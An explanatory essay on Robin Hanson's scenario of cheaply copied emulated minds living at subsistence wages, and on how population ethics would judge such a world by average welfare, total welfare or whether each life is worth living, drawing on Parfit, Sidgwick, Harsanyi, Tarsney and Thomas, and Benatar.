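# Emulated minds and the quality of their lives: judging a future population by its average or by whether its lives are worth living

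## Emulated minds and the two standards for judging them

An emulated mind, or em, is software that reproduces the workings of a particular human brain closely enough to think and behave as that person would. Nobody has built one. The idea assumes that what a brain does depends on its cells, their states and the connections between them. If so, a detailed enough model of these, running on a fast enough computer, should do the same things. An em would start with the memories, skills and temperament of the person whose brain it reproduces, and whoever controlled its file could copy it.

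Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued since 1994 that cheap copying would produce an enormous population of emulated minds, or ems, who work long hours for little more than the cost of the computers they run on. Whether that would be a good outcome is a question for population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes with different numbers of people. One way to judge such a population is by how well its lives go on average. Another is by whether its lives are worth living.

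### What an emulation would require

In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) call a model a "simulation" if it gives the same outputs as a brain by whatever means, and an "emulation" only if it produces them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It can write in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make something up. An emulation of the diarist would have the memory or would report that there was none. This difference matters for judging how an em's life goes, because a system that only imitates a person's cheerful prose gives little reason to think that anyone is cheerful.

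To build an emulation, researchers have to record how neurons behave in a living brain, map the brain's structure down to its synapses (the junctions between neurons), and then run a model that fits both sets of data and is connected to a real or virtual body. The mapping destroys the brain, since the usual method is to slice it into sections tens of nanometres thick. Recording is the harder problem at human scale. Zanichelli and colleagues expect single-neuron recording of whole mammalian brains to stay extremely difficult for the foreseeable future, so researchers building a human emulation would probably have to infer what many neurons do from how they look. Nobody knows how much detail is enough. Hormones and the brain's slower chemical signals may matter a great deal, and current models mostly omit them. Hanson warned in his first essay on the subject that models that are almost good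 enough, but get something like the hormonal regulation of emotion wrong, would likely go mad or attempt suicide.

Whole-brain mapping has progressed as far as the fruit fly. In September 2026 an international consortium published the wiring of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, the largest whole-brain map so far, which covers 166,700 neurons and took 44 person-years of work, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). In March the company Eon Systems had shown a model of 139,255 fly neurons moving a simulated body that walks and grooms, but the model cannot form memories, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026). In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) denies that anyone has uploaded a fly and points out that a wiring map shows how many connections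 there are between neurons, but not their exact strength or delay. The largest volume of human brain imaged at this resolution is about one cubic millimetre.

### From cheap copies to subsistence wages

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) supposes that researchers learn to model synapses and brain cells before anyone learns to write human-level intelligence from scratch. He compares creating an emulated mind, which he then called an upload, to porting software to a new machine, which a programmer can do without understanding the program as long as they understand the language it is written in. As of late 2026, that order looks unlikely because AI is far ahead of brain emulation, and Hanson says that affordable human-level AI would end the era he describes. The moral question doesn't depend on the forecast, since it requires only a possible world in which emulated minds are numerous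 and poor.

Copying an em means reading out its state and writing it to new hardware. The two minds are identical at that moment and then diverge. The new one needs no childhood or training, so the population can grow as fast as factories make hardware, provided somebody pays for it.

Hanson imagines an em who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't care whether there are more people like her. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. The original will keep her job, her spouse and her paintings, and the copy will start from scratch. Hanson says she might plausibly agree if she thinks the copy would consider its life "worth living", which depends on whether its wages and any starting wealth cover some minimum standard. The copy could even start with a loan for its own hardware, as long as its wages are high enough to repay the loan and still cover that minimum.

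She can repeat this reasoning and keep making copies. Each one adds to the supply of contract lawyers and pushes the wage down, until it reaches her minimum. Even if most ems reject this reasoning, a few who accept it can fill the market by themselves, because only the wage limits how many copies they make. Lawyers with higher minimums lose their jobs even as the number of lawyers rises. A judgement about whether life is worth living therefore determines how low wages can fall.

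That floor then falls, because people differ in how little they would accept and those who accept least leave the most copies. The population comes to consist of capable people who value life "even when life is hard or short". Lenders speed this up by looking for such people, who are the most likely to repay. Hanson considers two points at which wages could stop falling. One is where no productive em thinks another copy is worth making at the going wage. The other is bare subsistence, where any further cut would lower an em's output so much that the em could not afford even the reduced standard of living. He expects selection to wear away the first limit, but he doesn't expect ems to become as poor as possible. They would still spend on what keeps them productive, but not on "frills" that add too little to long-run output.

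In *The Age of Em* (2016, revised 2018), Hanson estimates that by the time 1,000 scanned humans compete for jobs and engineers have found 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds, almost all wages will have fallen to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and supporting utilities. If running an em costs a dollar an hour, an hour's work pays up to about four dollars. Part of the difference pays for time off. An em who works half of a 24-hour day, on hardware that runs all day, must earn at least twice the hourly running cost for each hour worked to break even.

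Economists call wages like these Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that when population can grow faster than output, pay falls to near subsistence. His prediction has not held over the last two centuries. A post on the economics site Econlib calls the model a "colossal failure" for biological humans but argues that it will apply once minds can be copied like software. That seems right as far as it goes. Human wages could rise because people take decades to raise and many choose to have few children, and neither limit applies to ems. Laws could still stop wages from falling. Hanson assumes competitive markets with little regulation, and he accepts that strong global coordination to limit copying would prevent his result, though he thinks it would require a level of surveillance that is hard to manage.

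Life at this wage looks different from historical poverty. Ems work perhaps 12 hours of each subjective day (a day as the em experiences it), which may be much shorter than a calendar day because ems can run faster than humans. Most are at or near the age of peak productivity, which Hanson puts at 50 or more subjective years. Their work is competitive, and he expects more punishment on the job than is usual now. But they need not suffer hunger, sickness, grime or physical pain, and they spend their leisure in virtual worlds "of spectacular comfort, beauty, and artistry". In this scenario, time is the scarce good, because every hour of rest uses hardware that somebody has to pay for. Spurs, which are copies made for a short task and then ended or retired, do much of the work.

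After a few subjective centuries, an em's mind grows too inflexible to compete with younger ones, and the em retires. Retirement can be very cheap because running costs are roughly proportional to speed. An em running at a thousandth of human speed costs about a thousandth as much per calendar year as one running at human speed. The cost per year of experience stays the same, however, so slowing down only spreads the retiree's remaining life over a much longer period of history. If em civilisation breaks down during that period, the retiree loses the rest of that life.

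Most ems in the scenario fear mind theft, in which someone steals a copy of an em and can then torture or enslave it. Hanson thinks slavery would be possible but would bring little profit, because free ems already work for close to their running cost. This argument addresses only the profit motive, so it doesn't rule out abuse by someone who wants to be cruel.

### The assumption that ems are conscious

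Nothing so far settles whether an em would feel anything. Zanichelli and colleagues deliberately leave consciousness out of their survey. Hanson sidesteps the question in his 1994 essay, arguing that a good model of a brain must act as if it feels, because the original does. He predicts that many people will therefore believe it feels, but they could all be mistaken.

When Hanson's book came out, the economist Bryan Caplan argued on Econlib (2016) that its whole analysis tacitly assumes an extreme version of the claim that ems are as human as anyone else. He said a truly agnostic author would have given roughly half the book to the biological humans living through the em era, and estimated that Hanson gave them about 2%. In a longer list of complaints, also on Econlib, he wrote that Hanson "only pretends to dodge philosophy of mind".

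Caplan's point is not a very strong criticism of the forecast, because wages, working hours and city sizes follow from what ems do, whether or not they feel anything. He is right, however, about any verdict on the em world, since if ems have no experiences, trillions of them add no welfare, good or bad, and only human lives are left to assess.

The discussion from here on assumes that ems are conscious, that they have the kinds of pleasures and pains the scanned humans had, and that their welfare counts as much as a human's. This is a substantial assumption, and experiments on flies provide little evidence about it. Readers who doubt it can treat the conclusions as conditional on it.

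### How Hanson judges the em world

Hanson evaluates the em era near the end of the book, in the chapter *Choices*. He sets aside people who care about nothing beyond the immediate future, and those who care mainly about the very distant future, for whom the em era matters chiefly through its effects on later ages. For everyone else, he says, the evaluation depends on the criteria, and he begins with those that people seem to use in practice.

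His evidence is a psychology paper. Bain, Hornsey and colleagues (2013), in *Collective futures*, ran eight studies with 595 participants in total, or about 74 per study on average. Participants imagined society in 2050 after some particular change: one study had climate change mitigated, others had relaxed abortion laws, legal marijuana, or a religious group with more power than now. They then rated how that society would differ from today's in its dysfunction and development (crime, inequality, technology and so on), in people's character and in people's values. The researchers wanted to know which of these projections went along with support for the change in the present. Only benevolence, the expected warmth and morality of people's character, did so consistently across the different topics, according to the passage that Hanson quotes in his blog post *What About The Future Matters?*

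Hanson takes this to show that people judge distant futures mainly by how warm and moral their inhabitants are, and he thinks the em world does well on that test. He expects that the ems who outcompete others will tend to be agreeable and conscientious, and that they will lie less and commit fewer crimes because most will be old in subjective years.

The inference is loose because Bain and colleagues measured what correlated with attitudes to familiar policies a few decades ahead, in societies of ordinary humans. None of their participants considered a population of copied minds. Hanson also suggests that people thinking about remote times may talk about kindness and honesty partly to make a good impression by showing respect for shared norms, which would make the pattern a weaker guide to what is good. By his account, the people surveyed cared little about future population or future pleasure,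 which are close to the two things at issue here, how many minds there are and how their lives feel to them. A world of kind and honest workers would therefore pass the test of warmth and morality even if they were all miserable.

His second criterion, which he calls utilitarian, deals with that problem. It counts how many creatures find their lives worth living. He says the em world does well here too, because productive people are happier. But under this criterion, a life that is barely worth living adds as much as a superb one. The criterion also relies on the ems' own judgment, and competition will have selected them for finding life worthwhile on very little.

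It is less clear how far Hanson himself endorses either test. When Caplan asked him to rate the Age of Em from 0 (hell) to 10 (paradise), Hanson stressed in his answer, also published on Econlib in 2016, that the book presents him as an expert on facts, not values. The chapter is therefore best read as a report of how his forecast scores on other people's criteria.

### Lifetime welfare and the two standards

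Judging a population by more than its size requires a measure of how well each life goes. Lifetime welfare is how good a whole life is for the one who lives it, expressed as a number that can be negative. A life at the zero level is neither good nor bad for that person, and a life above it is worth living. Since the measure covers the whole life, one wretched year doesn't by itself put someone below zero. An em's usefulness to an employer counts only to the extent that it makes the em's own life better.

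Under the first standard, the average view, a population is better the higher its average lifetime welfare, counting everyone who ever lives. The second standard judges each life by whether its welfare is above a threshold, and the natural threshold is zero. The simplest way to rank whole populations by this standard is the total view, which sums welfare over all lives, so that every life above zero makes the world better and every life below zero makes it worse. Some philosophers set a higher threshold for new lives, which they call a critical level.

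A pair of imaginary worlds will serve to compare the standards:

| | Humans | Ems |
|---|---|---|
| World H | 10 billion at welfare 60 | none |
| World E | the same 10 billion at welfare 60 | 10 trillion at welfare 5 |

The humans are the same people in both worlds and do equally well in both, so nobody who would live in H is worse off in E. This is a simplification, because Hanson expects humans as a group to get rich quickly from owning capital but lose the ability to earn wages, which would be hard on anyone who owned nothing. Keeping the humans at 60 in both worlds leaves the ems, a thousand for each human, as the only difference between them.

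The units are arbitrary, but comparing the numbers requires that zero mark the same level of welfare for humans and ems, and that amounts of welfare be comparable between them, so that twelve ems at 5 have as much welfare in total as one human at 60. It also requires counting each em as one life, which will be harder to maintain with short-lived copies and ems that run at different speeds. The most important figure is the 5, which describes a life that is poor by the standard of the humans in the example but still worth living. Hanson's wage forecast doesn't guarantee that an em's life would be above zero.

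## Judging by the average

On the average view, the value of a population of $n$ lives with lifetime welfare $w_1, w_2, \dots, w_n$ is

$$\frac{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n}{n}.$$

World H has 10 billion humans at 60, so its average is 60. In world E, the same humans have 600 billion units of welfare in total and the 10 trillion ems have 50 trillion. That makes 50.6 trillion units over 10.01 trillion lives, or about 5.05 each. On this view E is far worse than H, although no human is worse off and every em has a life worth living. The humans hardly affect the average because there are a thousand ems for each of them. Doubling every human's welfare to 120 would raise E's average only to 5.11.

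In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1986) describes the average view as the principle that, other things being equal, it is better if people's lives go better on average. He remarks that many economists appeal to this principle and that some make it true by definition. Much of its appeal comes from the thought that improving lives matters more than adding more of them. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2024) gives an example in which 10 billion people have welfare 1, and the choice is between raising them all to 2 and creating new people at 1.5. The average view favors raising the existing people, however many new people could be created, because adding new people at 1.5 would always leave the average below 1.5. The view also avoids the repugnant conclusion, that a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better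 than a smaller one of excellent lives.

Many more philosophers discuss the average view than hold it. Tarsney and Thomas name only a few defenders, including the ecologist Garrett Hardin and the economist John Harsanyi.

### Population limits and Sidgwick's product

In *Utilitarianism*, a post on the group blog Crooked Timber, the economist John Quiggin (2026) argues that utilitarians started out closer to the average view and were wrong to move away from it. The early utilitarians, from Jeremy Bentham to John Stuart Mill, all favoured limiting population. They accepted Malthus's argument about population growth but not his rejection of birth control as a vice. Francis Place took serious legal risks in the 1820s to publish information about contraception. He opposed coercion and trusted families to decide sensibly once they had the means.

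This history is weaker evidence for the average view than it looks. Someone who cares about total welfare can also oppose population growth that pushes everybody towards subsistence, since the total may fall too. Tarsney and Thomas think Mill can be read as an averagist but find the textual evidence inconclusive.

The choice became explicit in 1874, when the Cambridge philosopher Henry Sidgwick asked in *The Methods of Ethics* what utilitarians should say if a larger population would be less happy on average. He thought nobody had formally noticed the problem. He proposed weighing the happiness the extra people enjoy against the happiness everyone else loses. On this view, population should grow until total happiness, the number of people multiplied by their average happiness, is as large as possible, which may be well past the point where the average peaks. If an island can support 10 people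 at an average happiness of 60, 15 at 45 or 20 at 30, the average is highest with 10 people, but the total is highest with 15, at 675 against 600 for either alternative.

Quiggin complains that Sidgwick asserts this without really arguing for it, and that later philosophers adopted it because his tone was authoritative. That is a little unfair, because Sidgwick does give a brief reason. He argues that if the goal is happiness on the whole, and one person's happiness matters only as a part of that whole, then an extra happy person adds another part. Quiggin's main disagreement is with the premise. He sees utilitarianism as a guide for public policy within a community, so he counts the people who are there and the children who will actually be born, but not hypothetical people who will never exist.

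*Against the Repugnant Conclusion*, an earlier post by Quiggin (2023), applies this to a family deciding whether to have another child. If the child is born, it counts equally with everyone else, but otherwise only the existing members count, because it makes no sense to give weight to somebody who doesn't exist. So if everyone in the smaller family would be better off than everyone in the larger one, the family should stay small.

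The philosopher Chris Bertram raised two objections in the comments on the 2026 post. He argued that policies affect people outside any given community, so there is no good reason to count only its members. He also argued that there is no clear line between children who will be born and hypothetical ones, because who gets born depends on what people decide. Quiggin replied that the search for an ethical theory with sound axioms and unlimited scope is bound to fail, much as Kurt Gödel's theorems showed that a similar project in mathematics would, so a restricted theory is the best available. Bertram called such restrictions ad hoc, and thought it more honest to follow the argument to its absurd conclusion and then reject utilitarianism.

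Quiggin's family case is persuasive because the existing members lose something when the child arrives, but the humans in world E lose nothing. If people who never exist get no weight, then H is no worse for lacking ems. That shows only that E isn't better than H. It doesn't support the average view's much stronger claim that E is far worse.

### The chooser who might turn out to be anyone

Harsanyi gave a more formal argument in 1953. In his thought experiment, someone must choose between two societies, knowing how well each person in them fares but not which person the chooser will be. The chooser has an equal chance of being anyone and cares only about their own welfare. In a society of $n$ people, the chance of being any particular one is $1/n$, so the chooser's expected welfare is the sum of everyone's welfare times $1/n$, which is the average. The chooser will therefore pick the society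 with the higher average. Quiggin relies on the same thought experiment, which he also associates with John Rawls's "veil of ignorance".

The argument favours averages over totals only when the two societies differ in size, because the two measures rank societies of equal size identically. Even then, it depends on the assumption that the chooser is certain to exist. Under that assumption, the chooser expects a welfare of 60 in H and 5.05 in E, and picks H. Suppose instead that the chooser has an equal chance of being any of the 10.01 trillion people who exist in at least one of the two worlds, and that never existing counts as zero. The chance of existing in H is then about one in a thousand, so expected welfare there is 60 divided by 1,001, or about 0.06. In E it is still 5.05, so the chooser picks E.

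Quiggin objects that the thought experiment can't work if the chooser has to consider the infinite set of possible people who will never exist. He is right about an infinite set, but comparing H and E requires only a finite one. A better objection is that nobody exists beforehand to enter a lottery for existence, and that it may make no sense to assign a welfare level, even zero, to someone who never exists. Both lotteries seem to assume an answer to the dispute they are supposed to settle. Harsanyi's argument makes clear what an averagist cares about, but it gives a totalist little reason to become one.

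### Good lives that make things worse

Many people see the average view's verdict on world E as an objection to that view. Parfit describes a similar case set before anyone had crossed the Atlantic. One group lives in Europe, Asia and Africa. A second group, in the Americas, is worse off, but its members have lives well worth living, and neither group knows of the other. Parfit thinks most people could not honestly say it would have been better if the Americas had been empty, since the second group's existence is bad for no one. An averagist has to say it would have been better, because the second group lowers the average. Ems would live alongside richer humans and probably work for them, so a critic of world E could also object that it is unjust. That is a separate objection, since an averagist would judge E just as harshly if the ems lived on another planet.

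The view also seems to give too little weight to numbers when it favours a smaller population. *Flavors of Utilitarianism* (2011), a blog post in favour of totals, objects that averagists must prefer one really happy person to a billion who are almost as happy. Quiggin answers a version of this objection by pointing out that people are social animals and castaways don't live well, so the supposedly better population of one can't exist. He expects that a shrinking humanity would eventually, perhaps at around 100 million people, become too small to sustain modern civilisation and would need more children again.

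That is sensible as policy, but it doesn't justify the principle. Parfit considers and rejects the same defence of the total view, whose worst implications are also impossible in practice. He draws a comparison with someone who believes that only the relief of suffering matters, and who must therefore regret that nobody can painlessly destroy all life. That regret is absurd whether or not the destruction is feasible. The defence is weaker still for ems, who could have as much virtual company as they liked even if few other people existed.

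The average view has worse implications when lives are not worth living. *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (Arrhenius 2000) quotes a case that Parfit called Hell Three, in which most people have lives much worse than nothing, and sadistic tyrants truthfully promise that any new children will suffer slightly less than their parents. On the average view, people ought to have these children. Similarly, suppose the only minds in existence are a billion stolen ems, tortured so badly that each has a welfare of −100. Adding a billion more at −90 raises the average to −95, so on the average view it is an improvement, though it creates a billion horrible lives and helps nobody. The encyclopedia entry *Repugnant Conclusion* (2013) gives an even starker comparison, in which the average view ranks one life of constant torture below millions of lives that are nearly as bad.

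Arrhenius also gave the name "sadistic conclusion" to the claim that, when no one else is affected, it can be better to add people with negative welfare than people with positive welfare. His numerical example concerns a compromise theory by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, which behaves like the average view when populations are large, but the same figures work for the average view. If the population is one person at 100, adding two people at 1 lowers the average to 34, while adding one person at −1 lowers it only to 49.5, because fewer people are added.

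At the scale of world E, adding 10 trillion ems with a quality of life of 5 to the 10 billion humans gives an average of 5.05. Adding 9 billion ems at −50 instead gives an average of about 7.9. An averagist who had to choose between these options would therefore create the 9 billion tormented minds.

A defender of the average view can point out that both additions are worse than adding nobody, so the view favors adding tormented lives only when there is no better option. This is a fair reply to the sadistic conclusion, which also follows from some rival views, including those with a critical level above zero. The reply doesn't help with Hell Three, where adding nobody is an option but is worse according to the average view. An averagist could add a rule that a life below zero always makes the world worse, but would then have to give up the idea that only the average matters.

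### Ancient Egypt and who belongs in the average

If the average includes everyone who ever lives, the value of a new life depends on how well long-dead people lived. An em whose quality of life is 5 raises the average if past lives averaged 3 and lowers it if they averaged 10. If an archaeologist found that ancient Egyptians were happier than anyone had thought, that would be a reason against running more ems today. Most people find this absurd, because the discovery changes nothing about the em or anyone it could affect.

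The simplest remedy is to average only over the people alive at a given time. Parfit dismisses it in a footnote because it implies that things would have been better if all but the best-off people had dropped dead. This would be a practical danger for ems, since deleting the 10 trillion would return the average in world E to 60. His own version avoids this flaw by counting everyone who ever lives, so someone who dies early stays in the average with a shorter and therefore usually worse life.

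In *The Sum of Averages*, Kalle Grill (2023) tries to stop past people's welfare from affecting how we judge future populations, without rewarding killing. To him and many others, the number of future people doesn't seem important so long as there are enough for rich and varied lives and the population continues through time. He therefore takes the average welfare at each time and adds the averages. According to the critique *Egyptians, Aliens and Okies: Against the Sum of Averages*, each person's lifetime welfare is averaged only with that of people born at roughly the same time. Killing people then doesn't raise the total, and how well the Egyptians lived no longer matters.

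However, the timing of the ems' lives now matters a great deal, even if the lives themselves are exactly the same. If the ems of world E are born in the same period as the humans, they lower that period's average from 60 to 5.05. If they are born in a later period that would otherwise have been empty, they add an average of 5 to a sum that already includes the humans' 60, which makes the world better.

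The "Okies" in the critical paper's title recall a joke, usually credited to the comedian Will Rogers, that migrants from Oklahoma to California raised the average intelligence of both states. Changing when someone is born can likewise raise the average quality of life in two periods. Suppose the first period has two people, whose lives rate 60 and 40, and the second has one person, whose life rates 10. The averages are 50 and 10, for a sum of 60. If the person at 40 is born in the second period instead, the averages become 60 and 25, and the sum rises to 85, although nobody's life is better.

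### What a large background population does to the verdict

The arithmetic behind the Egyptian objection can reverse the verdict on ems. Take $N$ lives that will exist whatever anyone does, with average welfare $b$, and add $n$ lives at welfare $w$. The change in the average is

$$\frac{Nb + nw}{N + n} - b = \frac{n(w-b)}{N+n}.$$

This is an improvement if and only if $w$ is above $b$, but its size also depends on $N$. If $N$ is small, the change soon approaches $w - b$ as lives are added, and further lives make almost no difference. If $N is much larger than any $n$ being considered, the denominator is practically the same for every option, so the options rank by $n(w-b)$. An averagist then ranks them like someone who adds up each new life's welfare above a threshold of $b$, so twice as many lives count twice as much.

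Tarsney and Thomas prove this for any two populations that the threshold view ranks differently, and give a formula for how large the background has to be. For worlds H and E, with a background whose average welfare is exactly zero, the formula gives 110 billion lives. At that size the 10 billion humans' 600 billion units are spread over 120 billion lives, so the average without ems is 5, the same as an em's welfare. If the background is any larger, the ems raise the average.

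Tarsney and Thomas cite an estimate that about 100 billion humans have ever lived. If those lives had an average welfare of zero, counting past humans alone would nearly reverse the verdict that the ems make things worse. But if their average was, say, 20, the ems would still make things much worse.

Counting animals changes the calculation. Tarsney and Thomas assume, conservatively, that 100 billion wild mammals have been alive at any given time since the dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago, and that a tenth of them died each year. This gives $6.6 \times 10^{17}$ past mammals, or 66,000 for every em in world E. They admit that nobody knows the average welfare of these animals, but think it was probably close to zero because most had short lives and many died in infancy. It may well have been negative. The table adds the ems of world E to the 10 billion humans under several assumptions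 about who else counts.

| Who else counts | Average without ems | Change from adding 10 trillion ems at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 60 | −54.9 |
| 100 billion past humans at 20 | 23.6 | −18.4 |
| The same, plus past mammals at 0 | 0.000004 | +0.000076 |
| The same, but with past mammals at −1 | −1 | +0.000091 |

The changes in the last two rows are tiny, but so are the other changes an averagist has to compare them with. Raising all 10 billion living humans from 60 to 70 would raise the average only one five-hundredth as much as adding the ems does in the third row. An averagist who counts past mammals at zero should therefore want an enormous population of poor ems for nearly the same reasons as a totalist. In the fourth row the threshold is about −1, so adding even ems at −0.5, whose lives are slightly worse than nothing, would count as an improvement.

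Giving animals less weight doesn't easily restore the original verdict. Tarsney and Thomas consider the philosopher Shelly Kagan's suggestion that a mouse might count as a fiftieth of a person. If every past mammal counted that little, the background would still be equivalent to about $10^{16}$ lives. With past humans at 20 and mammals at zero, the ems make things worse only if all past mammals together count for fewer than 410 billion lives, which is less than a millionth of a life each. Weighting by both lifespan and number of neurons in the cortex cuts the total to roughly $10^{13}$. That is about as many lives as there are ems, so doubling the number of ems would no longer double their value, but adding them would still raise the average. (The same weights would also shrink the contribution of very short-lived copies, which the example treats as whole lives.)

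An averagist could instead ignore everyone whom present choices can't affect, including everyone in the past. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has discussed a restriction of this kind. Tarsney and Thomas object that it replaces the aim of making the world better with that of making one's own future better, and that it can set people with identical values against each other. In their example, Ann (the name is added here) and Bob each average only over lives that aren't already over. Ann first creates either one person at 0, who will be dead before Bob chooses, or one person at −1, who will still be alive. Bob then creates either three people at 5 or one at 6.

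If Ann creates the person at 0, Bob ignores that life and creates the one person at 6, which leaves Ann with an average of 3. If she creates the person at −1, Bob has to include that life in his average, so he does better by creating three people at 5, and he and Ann both get an average of 3.5. Ann therefore creates a life worse than nothing to influence Bob. Both would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three at 5, which averages 3.75 for Ann and 5 for Bob.

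The background population is large even if we ignore the past. By a conservative estimate, about $10^{12}$ wild mammals will live over the next century, and most human decisions will hardly change how many live at each level of welfare. If these animals' average welfare is zero, they alone would bring the average without ems down to about 0.6, and adding ems at 5 would raise it. The average view condemns world E only if animals count for practically nothing or had fairly good lives.

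A large background population also undermines one of the main reasons for adopting the average view. When $b$ is zero, adding enough lives barely above zero is better than adding any given number of excellent ones, which is very close to the repugnant conclusion. When $b$ is positive, adding enough lives that are worth living but below $b$ is worse than adding any given number of miserable ones. Tarsney and Thomas note that the average view has both implications, in different circumstances, whereas a view that adds up welfare above a fixed threshold has only one of the corresponding problems.

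The threshold could be almost anything once minds beyond Earth are counted. If most minds in the universe belong to distant civilisations, then $b$ is their average welfare, and whether to create ems depends on how well they live. It could even depend on what those civilisations want, since they could change their average on purpose. In an earlier version of the paper, Tarsney and Thomas (2022) imagine totalists in the Andromeda galaxy who breed quintillions of tiny animals with bland lives of near-zero welfare, and send proof of this to averagists in the Milky Way. The averagists' threshold then falls towards zero, so they start to act like totalists.

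## What makes a life worth living, and where zero lies

We can rank worlds H and E by their averages without knowing where zero is. If every life in both worlds were 6 units worse than assumed, the humans would be at 54 and the ems at −1, and H would still have the higher average. The ranking by total would flip, because E is far ahead with the ems at 5, but at −1 they subtract 10 trillion units from the humans' 540 billion. So anyone who judges ems by whether their lives are worth living needs to know what a life at zero is like.

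People use the phrase "worth living" in at least four ways, so the phrase alone doesn't settle where zero lies. It can mean that a life has more pleasure than pain, that whoever lives it prefers it to never having existed, that they would not end it now, or that it has enough of the things that are good in themselves.

### One em's working life

Suppose Ines, a copy of a contract lawyer, works for 200 subjective years and then retires for 20. On a working day she spends 12 hours on tense, slightly unpleasant tasks, 4 hours on leisure she enjoys a good deal, and 8 hours asleep. We can score each hour by its hedonic tone, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant it feels at the time. An hour of work scores −1, an hour of leisure 2.5 and an hour of sleep 0, so a working day totals −2. In retirement she has 16 mildly pleasant waking hours a day, each scoring 1, so a day totals 16. Multiplying each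 daily total by the number of years gives −400 for her working years and 320 for her retirement, or −80 for her whole life.

*The Elements of Well-Being* defines hedonism as the theory that well-being consists in pleasures minus pains. By that measure, Ines's life is below zero.

Now suppose someone asks her after 150 years of work whether she wants to stop. She has a good hedonic reason to say no. The 300 units of displeasure behind her have already happened, and what lies ahead is 50 more working years and all of her retirement, which together come to 220. Her life is worth continuing by the same measure that puts the whole of it below zero. She may also want to go on for reasons that have nothing to do with pleasure. On the podcast Minds Almost Meeting, in the episode *Is Life Worth Living?*, Hanson said that people can coherently want to keep going even if their lives are full of pain,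 because the alternative is not existing at all. (How much such a wish proves about the life is a separate question.)

Whether she would rather never have existed depends on how she sees the 150 years she has already lived. She could wish that nobody had made the copy and still refuse to end her life now. Or she might have forgotten most of the dull afternoons, remember the cases she won, and be glad to exist, although every hour felt exactly the same at the time. In the same episode, the philosopher Agnes Callard described a distinction Bernard Williams drew. People want some things, such as food or a room at a bearable temperature, only given that they are going to exist anyway. What Williams called "ground projects" give them a reason to exist in the first place. According to Callard, he thought such projects could hold a person's interest for perhaps 100 to 300 years, and Ines's career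 falls within that range.

The last test may put her well above zero. Many philosophers think that friendship, knowledge and achievement are good for people beyond the pleasure they bring, and Ines may have a long marriage, a deep understanding of the law and clients whom she really helped. But she could also fail this test without knowing it. *The Elements of Well-Being* describes an amateur sleuth who spends her last five years investigating how a child disappeared and dies wrongly believing that she has found out. It would be easy to put an em in the same position. An employer testing changes to Ines's mind could give her invented cases for decades, and she would feel just as satisfied with her work.

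Smuts (2013) argues in *Five Tests for What Makes a Life Worth Living* that whether a life is worth living is probably not strictly a matter of welfare. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades doesn't make his own life go better, but we may still think his life was worth living. An em who helped to cure a disease might have a life with this kind of worth, which lifetime welfare leaves out.

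### Benatar on starting a life

After 150 years, Ines has a future to lose, but nobody existed to lose one before the copy was made. A life can therefore be worth continuing even if it wasn't worth starting. In *Every Conceivable Harm*, the South African philosopher David Benatar defends the extreme view that coming into existence is always a harm, so no life with any pain in it is worth starting. He denies that this commits him to recommending suicide.

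His argument has four premises. The presence of pain is bad, and the presence of pleasure is good. The absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it. The absence of pleasure, however, is not bad unless somebody is deprived of it. For Ines, this gives:

| | Ines exists | Ines never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Present, which is bad | Absent, which is good |
| Pleasure | Present, which is good | Absent, which is not bad |

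Benatar is comparing the columns. The absence of pain on the right is better than the pain on the left, but the absence of pleasure on the right is no worse than the pleasure on the left. Never existing therefore has one advantage and no disadvantages, whatever the amounts of pleasure and pain. David Boonin, one of his critics, imagines a child who will have a million units of pleasure and only 100 of pain. On Benatar's view, even that child is harmed by coming into existence.

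He supports the last two premises by arguing that they explain four judgements that many people share:

- We have a duty not to create miserable people, but no duty to create happy ones.
- It is odd to have a child for the child's own sake, but not odd to avoid having one because the child would suffer.
- Parents can regret, for a suffering child's sake, that they had the child, but they can't regret for a happy child's sake that they never had it.
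- We are sad about people who suffer far away, but not about the happy people who are missing from uninhabited islands.

Several critics offer other explanations. Elizabeth Harman suggests that our reasons not to cause suffering are stronger than our reasons to cause good experiences. Draper (2023), in *Benatar and Beyond*, finds this unsatisfying because it doesn't explain why adding decades of happiness to an existing person's life matters so much more than creating someone who will have decades of happiness. Thaddeus Metz proposes that we may create a life if and only if it would be worth continuing once begun, and Benatar answers that this only restates the first judgement. Boonin's more promising proposal is that it is wrong to make things worse for a person who will actually exist. Creating a miserable em makes things worse for that em, but declining to create a happy one makes things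 worse for no one who will exist. Benatar accepts that this explains the judgement about duties, but argues that it can't explain the other three, which are about what is good or bad for people rather than what anyone ought to do.

He is probably right that his premises explain more of these judgements than any single rival. But they also imply that Boonin's child would have been better off never existing, and most people will be more confident that this is false than they are in their judgement about the uninhabited islands. Anyone who holds the total view will reject the island judgement, since on that view the absence of happy people who could have existed is a loss.

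Draper accepts all four premises but rejects the conclusion. On Draper's account, pain is bad whether or not the person who would feel it ever exists, but a person's pleasure has value only if the person exists at some time. The standards for comparing existing with never existing therefore depend on whether the person ever exists. If an em's joys far outweigh her pains, her life is better than never existing by the standards that apply if she exists. By the standards that apply if she never exists, only her pain counts, so never existing is better. Draper sees no reason to prefer one set of standards and concludes that the two outcomes are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. On this view, existing neither harms nor benefits the happy em. Zero still matters, because if an em's pains outweigh her joys, never existing is better by both sets of standards.

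Benatar allows one exception to his verdict. He says someone whose life contained only good would be neither harmed nor benefited by existing, and that we should be indifferent between such a life and none. The philosopher Campbell Brown objects that if two painless lives are each exactly as good as never existing, they should be as good as each other, but if one has more pleasure, it is plainly better. Draper's view escapes this objection, because two lives can each be incomparable with nonexistence while one is better than the other.

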